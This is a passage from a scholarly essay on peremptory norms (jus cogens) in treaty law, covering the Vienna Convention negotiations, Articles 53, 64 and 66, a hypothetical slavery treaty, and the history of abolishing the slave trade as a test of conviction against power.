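The practical danger was that a government might abandon a treaty it no longer wanted by claiming that the treaty violated a peremptory norm. The American delegate insisted that no state could escape its obligations by "suddenly adopting a unilateral idea of jus cogens". France added that an unclear rule would harm weaker states, which were the most eager to have it.

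Bulgaria replied that no major principle of international life had ever had to wait for lawyers to catalogue all its applications. Lebanon pointed out that governments could abuse any rule of international law as a pretext. Lebanon's point is fair, but a mistaken or dishonest claim under draft article 50 could do much more damage than misreading a fishing clause, which usually leaves the rest of the treaty in place. Under the draft article, a single forbidden provision made the whole treaty void.

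### How "as a whole" entered the text

Governments tried several ways to narrow the definition. Britain proposed that states specify the peremptory norms from time to time in protocols (supplementary treaties). This would have produced a list, but each protocol would have required a new negotiation, so adding a norm could presumably have taken decades. Britain withdrew the proposal.

The United States proposed an amendment under which a norm would count as peremptory only if the world's legal systems recognized it in common. That test might have let a single major legal system block a norm. The conference's main committee, which included every delegation, rejected the amendment by 57 votes to 24, with 7 abstentions. It accepted another American change, the words "at the time of its conclusion", which made clear that the article voided a treaty from the outset only if the treaty conflicted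 with a peremptory norm when states concluded it.

The approach that prevailed came from an amendment by Finland, Greece and Spain, which emphasized that a peremptory norm must be valid for the entire community of states. The drafting committee took this into account when it wrote that the norm must be "accepted and recognized by the international community of States as ...". This wording gave only a general answer to Norway's question about how a peremptory norm comes into being, and it did not specify which norms already qualified.

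Scheuner welcomed the new words because he took them to require universal recognition of a rule, which would keep peremptory norms few. The Commission's 2022 standard is more permissive, requiring only a very large and representative majority of states. The difference matters when a few states hold out, as France did in 1969.

### The bargain over the International Court of Justice

Even with a better definition, states had to decide who would apply it. According to the United Nations record of the 1967 debate, Canada approved the two draft articles but objected that they included no means of settling disputes. Japan went further at Vienna, arguing that a state should be able to use draft article 50 only if it accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, which would let the other side take it to court without asking for its consent again.

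In 1968 many states refused to accept any duty to submit such disputes to judges. Scheuner described a "strong phalanx" against it and linked this opposition to new states' long-standing reluctance to accept adjudication. Asian and African lawyers looked for a compromise before the second session. One formula that AALCO recorded was an optional protocol on compulsory settlement, from which each state could exclude the procedures it disliked. This would have done little to reassure Japan or Canada, because the states most likely to misuse the rule could have stayed out.

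The voting rules of the second session made a deal more attractive. In committee, a simple majority of those voting for or against was enough, but the full conference needed two thirds to adopt an article. By Villiger's figures, Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe supplied 66 of the 115 participating states, about 57 percent. They were unlikely to all vote together, with Japan among them, and even then they would have needed support from Latin America or the West to reach two thirds. The Western states also needed votes from other states, and the full conference rejected the general article they sought on compulsory settlement of disputes, article 62 *bis*.

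Ten African and Arab states then offered a compromise. The official records (United Nations, 1971) list them as Ghana, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Kuwait, Lebanon, Morocco, Nigeria, Sudan, Tunisia and Tanzania. Their proposal combined a declaration, a new article and a resolution, so that governments could accept something unwelcome in return for something they wanted.

The new article became Article 66. If two states disagree about whether a peremptory norm has made a treaty void, either may take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, unless both prefer arbitration. Most other disputes about the invalidity or termination of treaties go only to conciliation, in which a commission makes recommendations that the parties may ignore. Western governments therefore secured access to a court for the ground of invalidity they feared most, while opponents of compulsory jurisdiction prevented it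 from covering the other grounds.

The declaration favoured universal participation in the Vienna Convention. The conference had invited only members of the UN or its specialized agencies and parties to the Court's statute, a formula that excluded East Germany, among others. Socialist countries objected to this, so they too gained something from the declaration, although it did not itself admit any state.

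Articles 53 and 64 each received between 80 and 89 votes in favour, more than two thirds. This was modest support by the conference's standards, since 66 of the convention's 85 articles received at least 90. Article 66 received fewer than 80 and drew a relatively large number of negative votes or abstentions. The conference adopted the whole convention on 22 May 1969 by 79 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. France cast the only vote against, then refused to sign and stayed out of the convention because of its objection. That objection did not keep peremptory norms out of international law, and it seems to have faded by the early 2000s.

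The Court's role has been less widely accepted. Aust observes that most of the reservations states made when joining the convention concern dispute settlement. In 2006, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, the Court held that Article 66 does not reflect customary law, so it binds only parties to the convention. Other states can therefore be subject to peremptory norms without the safeguard that persuaded some governments to accept Article 53.

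### Consent and power in the negotiations

Consent explains much of this history. Governments commented on the draft, amended it, traded concessions and voted, and a large majority accepted a procedure that could later bind them to norms nobody had yet named. But France had the rights of the human person in mind, the Soviet Union stressed non-interference, and several former colonies wanted self-determination. Each could support the category without agreeing on which norms belonged in it, so the votes on Article 53 are weak evidence that states consented to any one of those norms.

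The Commission's claim to be describing existing law also needs some caution. Tladi accepts it because many governments called peremptory norms an established part of international law. Scheuner thought that introducing the concept was "more like a process of international legislation". Scheuner's description fits the bargaining better, particularly the bargaining over who would decide disputes. If Scheuner is right, France's negative vote is a real difficulty for the consent account, because the other states did more than record a rule that France had already accepted.

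Of the explanations based on power, the strength of a voting majority explains the American defeat by 57 votes to 24 better than the dominance of strong states does. New states also had an interest in the outcome. They helped defeat a Finnish proposal to strike out only the offending clauses of a treaty, and Scheuner suspected that some hoped total nullity would help them cancel inherited treaties. But the majority could not simply impose its will, or it would not have needed Article 66. The two-thirds rule gave the minority bargaining power, and African and Arab governments designed the compromise themselves.

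Moral conviction is harder to see in the votes, although delegates had it. Mustafa Yasseen, Iraq's member of the Commission, had said in 1966 that no specialist could dispute that an agreement to institute slavery was void, and no delegation at Vienna defended such an agreement. But no government was openly proposing one by then, and Scheuner called the slave trade and piracy "more hypothetical" examples. States gave up nothing by condemning those treaties in 1968, whereas the slave trade was still profitable when Britain began pressing other governments to abandon it a century and a half earlier.

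## What a new peremptory norm does to existing treaties

States once lawfully signed slave-trading treaties, so the Vienna Convention also had to cover treaties that were valid when made but later conflicted with a new peremptory norm. Lawyers call such a norm *jus cogens superveniens*, or a supervening norm. The rules for these treaties are spread over several articles and are much less severe than the rules for treaties that were forbidden from the start.

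An invented example shows how the articles fit together. Suppose two states, Norland and Sudria, sign a treaty while international law still permits slavery. One clause fixes their border along a river. Another requires Norland to catch slaves who escape across the river and return them to Sudria, which pays 100,000 crowns in advance for this service. Norland returns fifteen people a year. In the treaty's twentieth year, the ban on slavery becomes peremptory. Assume the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* applies between the two states throughout.

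### When the treaty loses its force

The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* explains that the Commission chose the words "becomes void and terminates", now in Article 64, to make clear that a new peremptory norm has no retroactive effect on a conflicting treaty. The treaty between Norland and Sudria was therefore valid for twenty years, and Norland's duty to return every fugitive to Sudria ended in the twentieth year. Until then, Sudria could have complained if Norland had refused to return one.

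If the two states had signed the same text a year later, Article 53 would have applied instead. The treaty would have been void from the start, and Norland would never have had any duty to make returns to Sudria.

According to the International Law Commission's 2022 commentary, an existing treaty that conflicts with a new peremptory norm becomes void when states accept and recognize the norm as one that permits no derogation. This does not require a court ruling or a complaint from a party. Ordinary customary rules and unilateral promises by states also lose effect, but only to the extent that they conflict with the new norm.

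Whether a treaty conflicts with the norm depends on how one reads it. Under the Commission's conclusions, interpreters should prefer, as far as possible, a reading that avoids the conflict. In 2016, for example, the European Union's Court of Justice interpreted a trade agreement with Morocco in light of the right of self-determination. The court concluded that the agreement did not extend to Western Sahara, so it did not need to strike anything down. This technique can save a vague treaty, but not Norland's promise to return escaped slaves, because no reading of that promise is compatible with a ban on slavery.

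### Saving the rest of the treaty

Article 44 prohibits any separation of clauses in a treaty that is void under Article 53. If Norland and Sudria had signed after the ban became peremptory, they would have lost their border clause too, even if it had nothing to do with slavery. The Commission explained in 1966 that concluding such a treaty is itself contrary to a peremptory norm. The parties to an older treaty did nothing unlawful by signing it, and under Article 44 they may be able to keep part of it.

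By default, the whole treaty still terminates. The parties can keep the provisions that do not conflict with the new norm only if those provisions meet three conditions.

The offending clauses must be separable in their application, so that the parties can carry out the rest of the treaty without them. Norland and Sudria can observe a river border without returning slaves. A clause that set up guard posts for holding captured fugitives would also have to be dropped, because it exists only to help carry out the forbidden clause.

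The parties' acceptance of the offending clauses must also not have been "an essential basis" of their consent to the treaty as a whole. Whether it was depends on the text, the negotiating records and the other circumstances. If the two governments had settled the border months earlier and added the slave clause at the request of Sudrian landowners, the border clause could survive. It could not survive if Sudria gave up its claim to the far bank only because Norland promised to return fugitives. The International Law Commission defends this condition on the ground that treaties rest on consent, and in the second case Sudria never consented to the border alone. That seems right, but the more the parties cared about the forbidden bargain, the less of their treaty survives, and other people may have come to rely on the parts that are lost.

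Finally, continuing to perform the rest of the treaty must not be unjust. The Commission takes this to refer mainly to the balance of rights and duties between the parties, although effects on outsiders can also count. Sudria might object that it would be left with a border it had accepted as part of a larger exchange. A tribunal could weigh that objection against the interests of villagers who had built their lives around the river for twenty years.

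Under Article 62, a state cannot use a fundamental change of circumstances to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary. Article 64 contains no such exception for boundary treaties, so a border clause has to meet the same three conditions as any other clause.

### Notice, objection and judgment

Article 64 ends a conflicting treaty automatically, but a party that wants to rely on this must follow the same procedure as for a treaty void under Article 53. Under Article 65, it must notify the other parties in writing of its claim, its reasons and what it proposes to do. They normally have at least three months to object. If none objects, the party may go ahead. Otherwise, the parties must seek a solution through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means. If they find none within twelve months, either side may take the dispute to the International Court of Justice under Article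 66.

Suppose Norland gives notice that it will stop returning fugitives but will continue to respect the river border. Sudria objects that the entire treaty has terminated and that the far bank is in dispute again. Sudria can argue this without defending slavery, so the two states may agree completely about the peremptory norm and still spend years in court over whether the border clause is separable from the clause on fugitives.

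It is less clear what Norland should do about new fugitives in the meantime. The International Law Commission writes that a party cannot excuse itself from performing a treaty by unilaterally declaring it contrary to a peremptory norm, and that the procedure must confirm the invalidity before anyone relies on it. Read literally, this would require Norland to keep sending people back into slavery for more than a year. But if the norm has emerged, it already binds Norland, and the Commission's conclusions allow no excuse for breaching it. Norland probably must stop sending people back at once, but if a court later finds that there was no such norm, Norland will have broken the treaty.

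Norland does not lose its claim by waiting. Under Article 45, a state can lose the right to invoke some grounds, such as error or fraud, if it goes on accepting the treaty after it learns the facts. The article does not apply to conflicts with peremptory norms, old or new. Norland could observe the treaty for another decade and still invoke Article 64 if Sudria then demanded a fugitive.

For states that Article 66 does not bind, the Commission recommended a similar procedure in 2022, with the same periods of three and twelve months. If the objecting state offers to submit the dispute to the Court or another body whose decision would bind both sides, the state that wants to end the treaty should wait for the decision. If the objecting state makes no such offer within the twelve months, the other state may go ahead under the procedure. This gives a state that wants to preserve a doubtful treaty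 some reason to make the offer, though the recommendation is not binding.

### What happens to past acts

Under Article 71(2), the parties no longer have to perform the treaty once it ends, but the rights, obligations and legal situations they created by carrying it out remain intact. However, the parties may maintain these only if doing so does not itself conflict with the new norm.

Norland can therefore keep the 100,000 crowns. Sudria paid them under a valid treaty, and keeping them does not itself violate the ban on slavery. If the money was meant to cover fifty years of returns, Sudria might ask for the unearned share back, but it is unclear under Article 71 whether Norland would have to repay it.

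Norland's return of the 300 people does not become unlawful in retrospect. But Sudria must free those who are still alive, because maintaining its claim to own them would mean continuing to hold them as slaves, which the new norm prohibits. Article 71 does not oblige either state to compensate them for the years before the norm emerged.

Article 71 may also preserve the border if the treaty fails the conditions for separability. The river became the border when the parties first carried out the treaty, and keeping the border there does not conflict with a ban on slavery. A tribunal would probably treat the border as a legal situation that continues after the treaty ends. If so, separability matters less for borders than for promises that require continuing performance, such as a duty to run a ferry.

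If a treaty was void from the outset, Article 71(1) requires the parties to bring their relations into line with the norm and to eliminate, as far as possible, the consequences of acts that relied on the offending provision. The International Law Commission describes the duty to eliminate consequences as one of best efforts. This duty does not cover acts that relied on harmless provisions, even though those provisions are void too. If Norland and Sudria had signed after the norm emerged, they would have to try to find and free everyone whom Norland had returned, but they would not have to demolish a customs house on the river. They would presumably have to reverse the payment, but the article does not specify whether the money should go to the state that paid for slave-catching or to the people who were caught.

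### The Saramaka agreement of 1762

A real agreement with some of the same features came before a court in 1993. On 31 December 1987, soldiers in Suriname attacked more than twenty unarmed Maroons, descendants of people who had escaped slavery, suspecting them of belonging to a rebel group. The soldiers drove off with seven of them, ordered them to dig, and killed six. The seventh, Richenel Voola, was badly wounded while trying to escape and died in hospital days later. Suriname accepted responsibility in 1991, so the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Aloeboetoe et al. Case* (1993) was about reparations.

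The victims belonged to the Saramaka people, among whom polygamy was common and many marriages were unregistered. The court therefore had to decide who their heirs were. Suriname wanted the court to apply Surinamese civil law. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which had brought the case, favoured Saramaka custom. It argued that the Saramaka had internal autonomy under a treaty they had made with the Netherlands on 19 September 1762.

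The judges saw no need to decide whether the agreement was an international treaty, because even if it was, it "would today be null and void" for conflict with *jus cogens superveniens*. Under the agreement, the Saramaka had promised to capture escaped slaves and hand them to the governor, who would pay 10 to 50 florins for each, depending on the distance. Another article allowed the Saramaka to sell their other prisoners to the Dutch as slaves. The judges concluded that no one could invoke such a treaty before a human rights tribunal.

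The outcome did not depend on this hypothetical remark. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights still took Saramaka custom into account, because Suriname's family law had no practical effect in the region and the state had not provided the facilities needed to register marriages and births there. It recognized several wives of the same man as his heirs. It departed from custom where it conflicted with the American Convention on Human Rights, for example by treating male and female ascendants alike. The International Law Commission cites the case as a judicial decision on the invalidity of treaties. It reports the hypothetical accurately but describes it as something the court "held", which overstates the remark's legal weight.

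The judges treated the whole agreement as void because of its slavery clauses, without discussing whether those clauses were separable. Yet the Inter-American Commission had relied on the agreement only for Saramaka self-government. The judges might well have reached the same result under Article 44. A colony that depended on slave labour presumably cared a great deal about the return of fugitives, so the promise to return them may have been an essential basis of Dutch consent. But self-government could still have survived under Article 71(2) as a legal situation, since letting a people follow its own family law does not conflict with the ban on slavery. The case is therefore decent evidence that judges accept the idea of a supervening norm, but it shows little about how they would apply the detailed rules.

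### Environmental law and the Danube dams

The International Court of Justice came close to considering Article 64 in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a system of locks on the Danube as a joint investment. Hungary later abandoned its part of the works, and Czechoslovakia began building a substitute that would divert the river on its own territory. On 19 May 1992, Hungary gave notice that it was terminating the treaty, effective six days later.

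One of Hungary's five arguments was that environmental law had developed since 1977 in ways that ruled out performing the treaty. It claimed that the old duty not to cause substantial damage to another state's territory had become a duty, owed to all states, to prevent such damage. Slovakia, which took over the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up, replied that none of these developments had produced a norm of *jus cogens* that could override the treaty.

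The International Court of Justice observed that neither side had contended that new peremptory norms of environmental law had emerged, so it did not have to examine the scope of Article 64. It still treated new environmental norms as relevant, because the treaty required the parties to protect nature and water quality, and they had to take those norms into account when deciding together how to do so. But Hungary's notice of termination did not end the treaty.

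The judgment shows that ordinary new law can change how states carry out a treaty, especially one with flexible clauses, but does not release them from it. Even a duty owed to all states would not have released them unless it was also peremptory. Hungary was willing to argue that the treaty had become impossible to perform, but it did not claim that any environmental norm was peremptory, probably because its lawyers thought in the 1990s that the claim would fail.

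The case also exposed a gap in the convention, which did not apply directly to the 1977 treaty. Article 4 limits the convention to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them, and it did not enter into force for any state until January 1980. This seriously limits Article 64, because old treaties are the most likely to conflict with a new norm. Customary law can fill much of the gap, and the International Court of Justice noted that both parties regarded Articles 65 to 67 as generally reflecting custom. But the International Law Commission takes this remark to refer primarily to the duty to consult, not to the Court's jurisdiction. That reading fits the Court's 2006 ruling that Article 66 is not customary law. A state that wanted to challenge a 1950 treaty under a new norm would therefore need another basis for jurisdiction.

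### The "dead letter" criticism

Neither of these cases applied Article 64, and it is hard to find one that did. Scheuner remarked in 1967 that the International Law Commission's draft articles on peremptory norms expressed a new legal idea that nobody had yet applied in practice. The examples the Commission collected for its 2022 commentary show more practice, but they mostly concern Article 53.

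In 1989, Australia and Indonesia signed a treaty on a zone of cooperation in the Timor Gap, the waters between Australia and Indonesian-occupied East Timor. When Portugal challenged the treaty, Australia acknowledged that it would be invalid if it conflicted with the right of self-determination. A decade earlier, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the US State Department's legal adviser wrote that the Soviet-Afghan treaty of 1978 would be void if it supported the intervention, because it would then conflict with the ban on the use of force. Both statements were conditional, and each concerned a norm that already existed when the parties signed the treaty.

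The Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, is harder to classify. The Netherlands cited it in 1963 as one of the few treaties regarded as contrary to international public order. Most people who call it void mean it was void from the outset, which is a claim under Article 53 or Article 52, the rule on treaties procured by threats of force. But the agreement predates the UN Charter, and the International Law Commission stated in 1966 that the rule on threats does not invalidate treaties made before the modern law on force. If that law arose only with the Charter, the agreement was objectionable but lawful when made, and became unlawful long after Germany had taken the territory.

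Because there are so few examples, some scholars doubt that the articles matter. The Commission cites Daniel Costelloe, who thinks it fair to ask whether they are "virtually a dead letter", and Antonio Cassese, who wondered if a supposed major advance had been "an outright flop". The Commission replies that courts and governments have rarely applied Article 53 because states generally do not make treaties that conflict with peremptory norms, not because states reject the rule.

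It is plausible that Article 53 deters states from making conflicting treaties, but this is hard to test. If no state signs a treaty to commit genocide, the rule may be deterring them, or they may never have wanted to. Deterrence does not work as an explanation for Article 64, which applies to treaties that states have already made. If new peremptory norms often emerged while states were still using treaties that conflicted with them, some of those treaties should have visibly ended under Article 64.

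The most likely explanation is that states abandon a practice before the ban on it becomes peremptory. By the time a very large and representative majority of states agrees that no treaty may permit the practice, most treaties that permitted it have expired, or the parties have replaced them or ended them by consent. That leaves few treaties for Article 64 to void. If this is right, governments give up few treaty rights when they accept a new norm, and they probably made any real sacrifice earlier, when they gave up the practice.

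### Dating the emergence of a norm

All of these rules depend on when the norm emerged, and there is seldom a good way to tell. Acceptance builds up over years through statements, votes and court rulings, not through ratification on a particular day, and governments disagree about how much is enough. Tladi's *Third report on peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2018) records that Romania took "a very large majority" to mean near-unanimity in practice, whereas China found the phrase as imprecise as "a large majority". Iran wanted the Commission to address who could determine whether a norm had met the criteria. According to AALCO, Ceylon was already concerned in the 1960s about how states would determine that a new norm had been established.

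In the example, the ban on slavery became peremptory in the treaty's twentieth year. In reality, lawyers might argue for any year between the fifteenth and the twenty-fifth. At fifteen returns a year, Norland would have sent back 150 people during that period, and it would be uncertain whether it had been performing a valid treaty or breaching a peremptory norm. If the states had signed the treaty within those ten years, the date the ban became peremptory would also decide whether Article 53 or Article 64 applied, and so whether they could save the border clause.

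Judges can often avoid dating a peremptory norm by asking only whether it exists now. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights did this when it wrote that the Saramaka agreement would "today" be void, without saying whether it had become so in 1863, 1926 or 1969. Knowing that the norm exists now is enough to refuse to enforce a treaty, but not to decide what the parties owe for past acts.

In 1966, the International Law Commission declined to say when the ban on force had arisen. It stated only that the rule against coerced treaties applied "at any rate" to those concluded since the UN Charter came into force. A court could be similarly cautious and date a new peremptory norm as late as the evidence reasonably allows. This would protect states that had relied on a treaty in good faith, at the expense of the people they had harmed while it was unclear whether the norm had emerged.

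## Did conviction or power outlaw slavery?

The ban on slavery grew out of bans on the slave trade, and for most of the nineteenth century international law barely restricted slavery itself. Individual states first forbade their own subjects to trade in slaves. Treaties then let states use their navies to stop one another's slave ships. States did not agree to abolish slavery everywhere until the twentieth century. Conviction and power mattered in different ways at each stage.

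### From the Asiento to the Congress of Vienna

In 1713 Spain granted Britain the *asiento*, a contract to supply Spanish America with 4,800 slaves a year for thirty years, and the two crowns confirmed it in the Treaty of Utrecht. Under the contract, a healthy adult counted as one unit and a child as only part of one. International law protected this contract like any other. Each side accused the other of breaking it, and the dispute helped cause a war in 1739. Over some four centuries, according to the German broadcaster DW, ships carried at least 12.5 million Africans across the Atlantic, and only 10.7 million survived the voyage.

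Denmark was the first to legislate against the slave trade, in 1792, partly because its ministers expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then pressure smaller countries. Britain and the United States both passed bans in March 1807. These laws bound only each state's own subjects and ports, so a Spanish captain could still trade in slaves, and a British captain often could too by sailing under a Spanish flag.

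At the Congress of Vienna, Britain tried to persuade other powers to adopt its ban on the slave trade. On 8 February 1815, eight powers declared the trade "repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality" and expressed a wish to end it. They set no date, and each remained free to decide when its own subjects would stop.

Judges soon had to decide whether such statements had changed the law. In 1816 a British vessel seized the French slave ship *Le Louis* off West Africa, and a court in Sierra Leone condemned it. Sir William Scott reversed that decision in London in 1817, holding that no state could search another's merchant ships in peacetime without its consent, and that slave trading was neither piracy nor a crime under the law of nations. Scott did not defend the trade, but he thought it wrong to free Africa by violating the independence of European states.

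The US Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *The Antelope* (1825). An American patrol had brought the ship into Georgia with some 280 Africans aboard, whom Spanish and Portuguese claimants wanted back. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the trade violated the law of nature, since everyone has a natural right to the fruits of their own labour. But he held that the law of nations depended on general usage and assent, and that no nation could make it for the others. The trade therefore remained lawful for those whose governments had not forbidden it. Most of the survivors went to Liberia as free people, but more than thirty remained enslaved as Spanish property.

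These judgments count against the view that moral recognition alone makes law. Both judges recognized that the slave trade was wrong, as the powers at Vienna had, yet it stayed lawful for every state that had not agreed to give it up.

### Treaties, mixed courts and gunboats

After *Le Louis*, Britain needed other states' permission to stop their slave ships, and it sought that permission through payment or pressure. Portugal and Spain agreed to mutual rights of search in 1817, and Britain paid Spain £400,000. Captured ships went before mixed courts, with judges from both countries, in places such as Sierra Leone and Havana. Jenny Martinez, in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (2008), counted more than 600 cases in these courts, which freed nearly 80,000 people. The early treaties let a patrol seize a ship only if it found slaves on board. Later ones, such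 as the Spanish treaty of 1835, also allowed seizure if the ship carried shackles or an unusual number of water casks.

Britain treated strong and weak states differently. France accepted mutual search in 1831, but French anger at the Royal Navy forced Britain to suspend the arrangement in 1845. The United States refused mutual search until 1862. But Parliament authorized searches of Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent in 1839, and of Brazilian ships in 1845. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, seized or burned slave ships there and exchanged fire with a fort at Paranaguá. Brazil passed an effective ban within months, and the number of slaves landed fell from over 50,000 in 1849 to roughly 3,000 in 1851.

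Britain justified these searches by an 1826 treaty in which Brazil had promised to treat slave trading as piracy. Brazil denied that the treaty gave British courts any right to judge its ships, and Scott would probably have disapproved of the searches too. The campaign for a new legal norm relied, at a decisive moment, on force of very doubtful legality. Britain treated Brazil differently from France, as the strong-state version of the power account predicts. But that difference concerns how Britain enforced the ban and does not explain why Britain wanted one.

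### From the slave trade to slavery

By the late nineteenth century the campaign had moved inland. In the Brussels Act of 1890, seventeen states, including the Ottoman Empire, Persia and Zanzibar, pledged to suppress the African slave trade. The first remedy they listed was to extend the administration, courts and armed forces of the "civilized" powers across African territory. At the conference, King Leopold II of Belgium won permission to levy import duties in his Congo Free State, supposedly to help pay for the fight against slavers. His officials later forced villagers to collect rubber under threat of death or mutilation.

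*In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the treaties against the slave trade as one of the first international regimes to enforce a humanitarian norm by military means, and abolition as a guiding aim of "civilizational" action. As late as 1935, Italy cited slavery in Ethiopia to justify invading the country. Such uses of abolition help explain why colonial governments were happy to sign, but they do not prove that it was a pretext from the start, since Britain had paid for patrols against the slave trade for decades before the European partition of Africa.

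States first agreed to abolish slavery itself in the 1926 Slavery Convention. It defined slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The parties promised to end it "progressively and as soon as possible", but set no deadline. They also continued to allow forced labour for public purposes, which colonial governments were using to build roads and railways. Strong states had thus left out the form of coercion they still practised, which also supports the power account. A supplementary convention in 1956 extended the duty of abolition to debt bondage, serfdom and some forms of forced marriage. Slavery was still legal then in a few countries, including Saudi Arabia, which abolished it in 1962.

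The International Court of Justice made its best-known remark on slavery in an unrelated case, *Barcelona Traction* (1970). Belgium sought compensation from Spain for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. The judges rejected the claim, and in doing so distinguished the duties states owe one another from those they owe to the international community as a whole. They gave protection from slavery as an example of the second kind.

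The majority in *Barcelona Traction* did not mention *jus cogens*. Every state has a legal interest in whether others observe a duty owed to all, but that does not settle whether two states can agree to set the duty aside. The International Law Commission's 2022 conclusions state that peremptory norms give rise to duties owed to all, but do not state that all such duties arise from peremptory norms. The case is therefore only indirect evidence that the ban on slavery is peremptory. The better evidence is that governments had stopped disputing the point by the time of the Vienna conference.

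### What the campaign cost Britain

If states ban only what is no longer profitable, Britain should have lost little by suppressing the slave trade. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Kaufmann and Pape tried to measure what it lost in lives, national security and income. They looked for the recorded case in which a state most harmed its own material interests for a moral principle, and chose Britain's campaign against the slave trade from 1807 to 1867. Some 5,000 Britons died, mainly of disease, and quarrels over ship searches contributed to war scares with the United States and Spain. They estimated the average yearly economic losses as follows.

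| Source of loss | Percentage of national income |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Business of shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
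| **Published total** | **1.78** |

The entries actually add up to 1.95. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with supplies to slave traders. A bigger reason for caution is that Britain spent only 0.05 percent of national income on suppression itself, less than the 0.23 percent that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996, by Kaufmann and Pape's own figures. Most of the rest is money that Britain might have earned if its slave economy had continued to grow. That is a real cost, but estimating it means guessing at a trade that never took place, and much of it is profit that would have come from slavery.

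Still, the sacrifice was large by any reasonable estimate. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805. In the thirty-five years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. People knew abolition would be expensive. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833, Parliament voted £20 million for slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Ministers expected the payment to require a 4 percent rise in taxes for ten years.

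Parliament also had chances to end the patrols, and in 1850 it defeated a motion to withdraw the African squadron. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study of these votes by Gwee and Tan, which found that ideology was the dominant factor behind support for the patrols. But the public would bear only so much expense. In 1846 Parliament equalized the duties on sugar grown by free and slave labour, after protection had cost consumers at least £5 million a year. British shoppers could now buy cheaper sugar from Cuba and Brazil, while the navy was trying to stop the supply of slaves to both.

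Kaufmann and Pape trace the British campaign against slavery to Protestant Dissenters, Christians outside the established Church, who saw slavery, aristocratic government and the Church hierarchy as parts of a single corruption for which God would punish England. They do not conclude that the British had come to believe in everyone's equal worth. The three largest Dissenting churches had only about 3.5 percent of the adult population in 1807 and 6 percent in the mid-1830s, but the Dissenters succeeded because the main parties were closely balanced and needed their support. In 1832, for example, Dissenters and their allies supplied the margin for a Whig victory, and emancipation followed a year later.

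So conviction explains the willingness to accept losses, and power explains why the state acted when it did. But a small bloc of voters inside one country held that power, which is easy to miss if one looks only at contests between states.

### Williams, Drescher and the economic explanation

The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that slavery had helped finance British industry, which then no longer depended on it. The West Indian colonies declined after American independence and produced more sugar than they could sell at a profit, while manufacturers came to resent the planters' protected market. On this view, abolition suited the country's strongest economic interests by 1807.

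Seymour Drescher answered Williams in *Econocide* (1977), arguing that the West Indian decline came after abolition and largely because of it. The trade figures mostly support him. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent between 1803 and 1807, and sugar production reached a record in 1805. Kaufmann and Pape call the decline thesis discredited, which goes a little too far. David Ryden argued in 2009 that a glut of sugar had cut planters' profits just before the vote. But a few years of low profits cannot explain why Britain kept up naval patrols against the slave trade for sixty years. Williams's other claim, that slavery helped to pay for industrialization, does not depend on the decline thesis.

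Britain's interests sometimes helped the abolitionists. In 1806 they won a ban on supplying slaves to foreign colonies and recently captured ones, which they presented as a way to weaken Britain's enemies in wartime. Once Britain had left the trade, it also had a motive to impose the same handicap on its competitors. Kaufmann and Pape reply that by the late 1830s, when Britain began to press hardest, a shortage of slaves abroad would have raised prices for British consumers and helped almost nobody except West Indian planters, who had lost their influence. This argument is convincing for the 1840s but less so for 1815, when the planters still had many allies in Parliament.

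### How dislike of slavery became action

Many people in Britain had disapproved of slavery for decades without doing anything about it. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown argues that some of them organized in the 1780s largely because of the American Revolution. British and American writers had accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, citing slavery as evidence. After losing the war, Britons could oppose the slave trade to show that their empire still deserved respect. Evangelicals hoped that a popular moral cause would win a hearing for religious reform. In Brown's account, the abolitionists sincerely hated slavery, but they acted on that hatred when doing so also served other things they cared about.

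Huemer would describe the result as a moral discovery, but that raises the question of how people who profited from slavery could have made it. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that those with power over others reason badly about what they owe them, because self-interest biases them and nobody can make them listen. Moral argument alone therefore seldom changes their minds. Anderson argues that changing them also takes contention, meaning practices such as petitions, boycotts, strikes and revolts, through which people refuse to go along with an injustice and demand an answer.

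On Anderson's view, conviction and power are partly a false choice, since victims who exercise power may teach the powerful that they are wrong. One objection is that bad causes also win by contention. Anderson replies that a change of belief counts as progress when it comes from correcting a known bias, and slaveholders who had never had to answer to the enslaved were extremely biased. That seems right for slavery, but the test would be harder to apply where each side can claim that the other has refused to listen.

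Enslaved people did much of the fighting against slavery. In Saint-Domingue, the richest French colony, they rose up in 1791. France abolished slavery in 1794, Napoleon tried to restore it in 1802, and the former slaves defeated his army and founded Haiti in 1804. In Jamaica, perhaps 60,000 people joined a revolt at the end of 1831, and the authorities executed more than 300. Parliament voted for emancipation less than two years later. By then it was hard to believe that planters could keep order without repeated bloodshed. Revolt did not always help the cause abroad. In the 1790s, defenders of the slave trade used the news from Saint-Domingue to frighten Parliament away from reform. Even so, none of the four predictions set out earlier accounts for people who had neither a state nor a vote and still made slavery more expensive to maintain.

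### The General Assembly's vote in 2026

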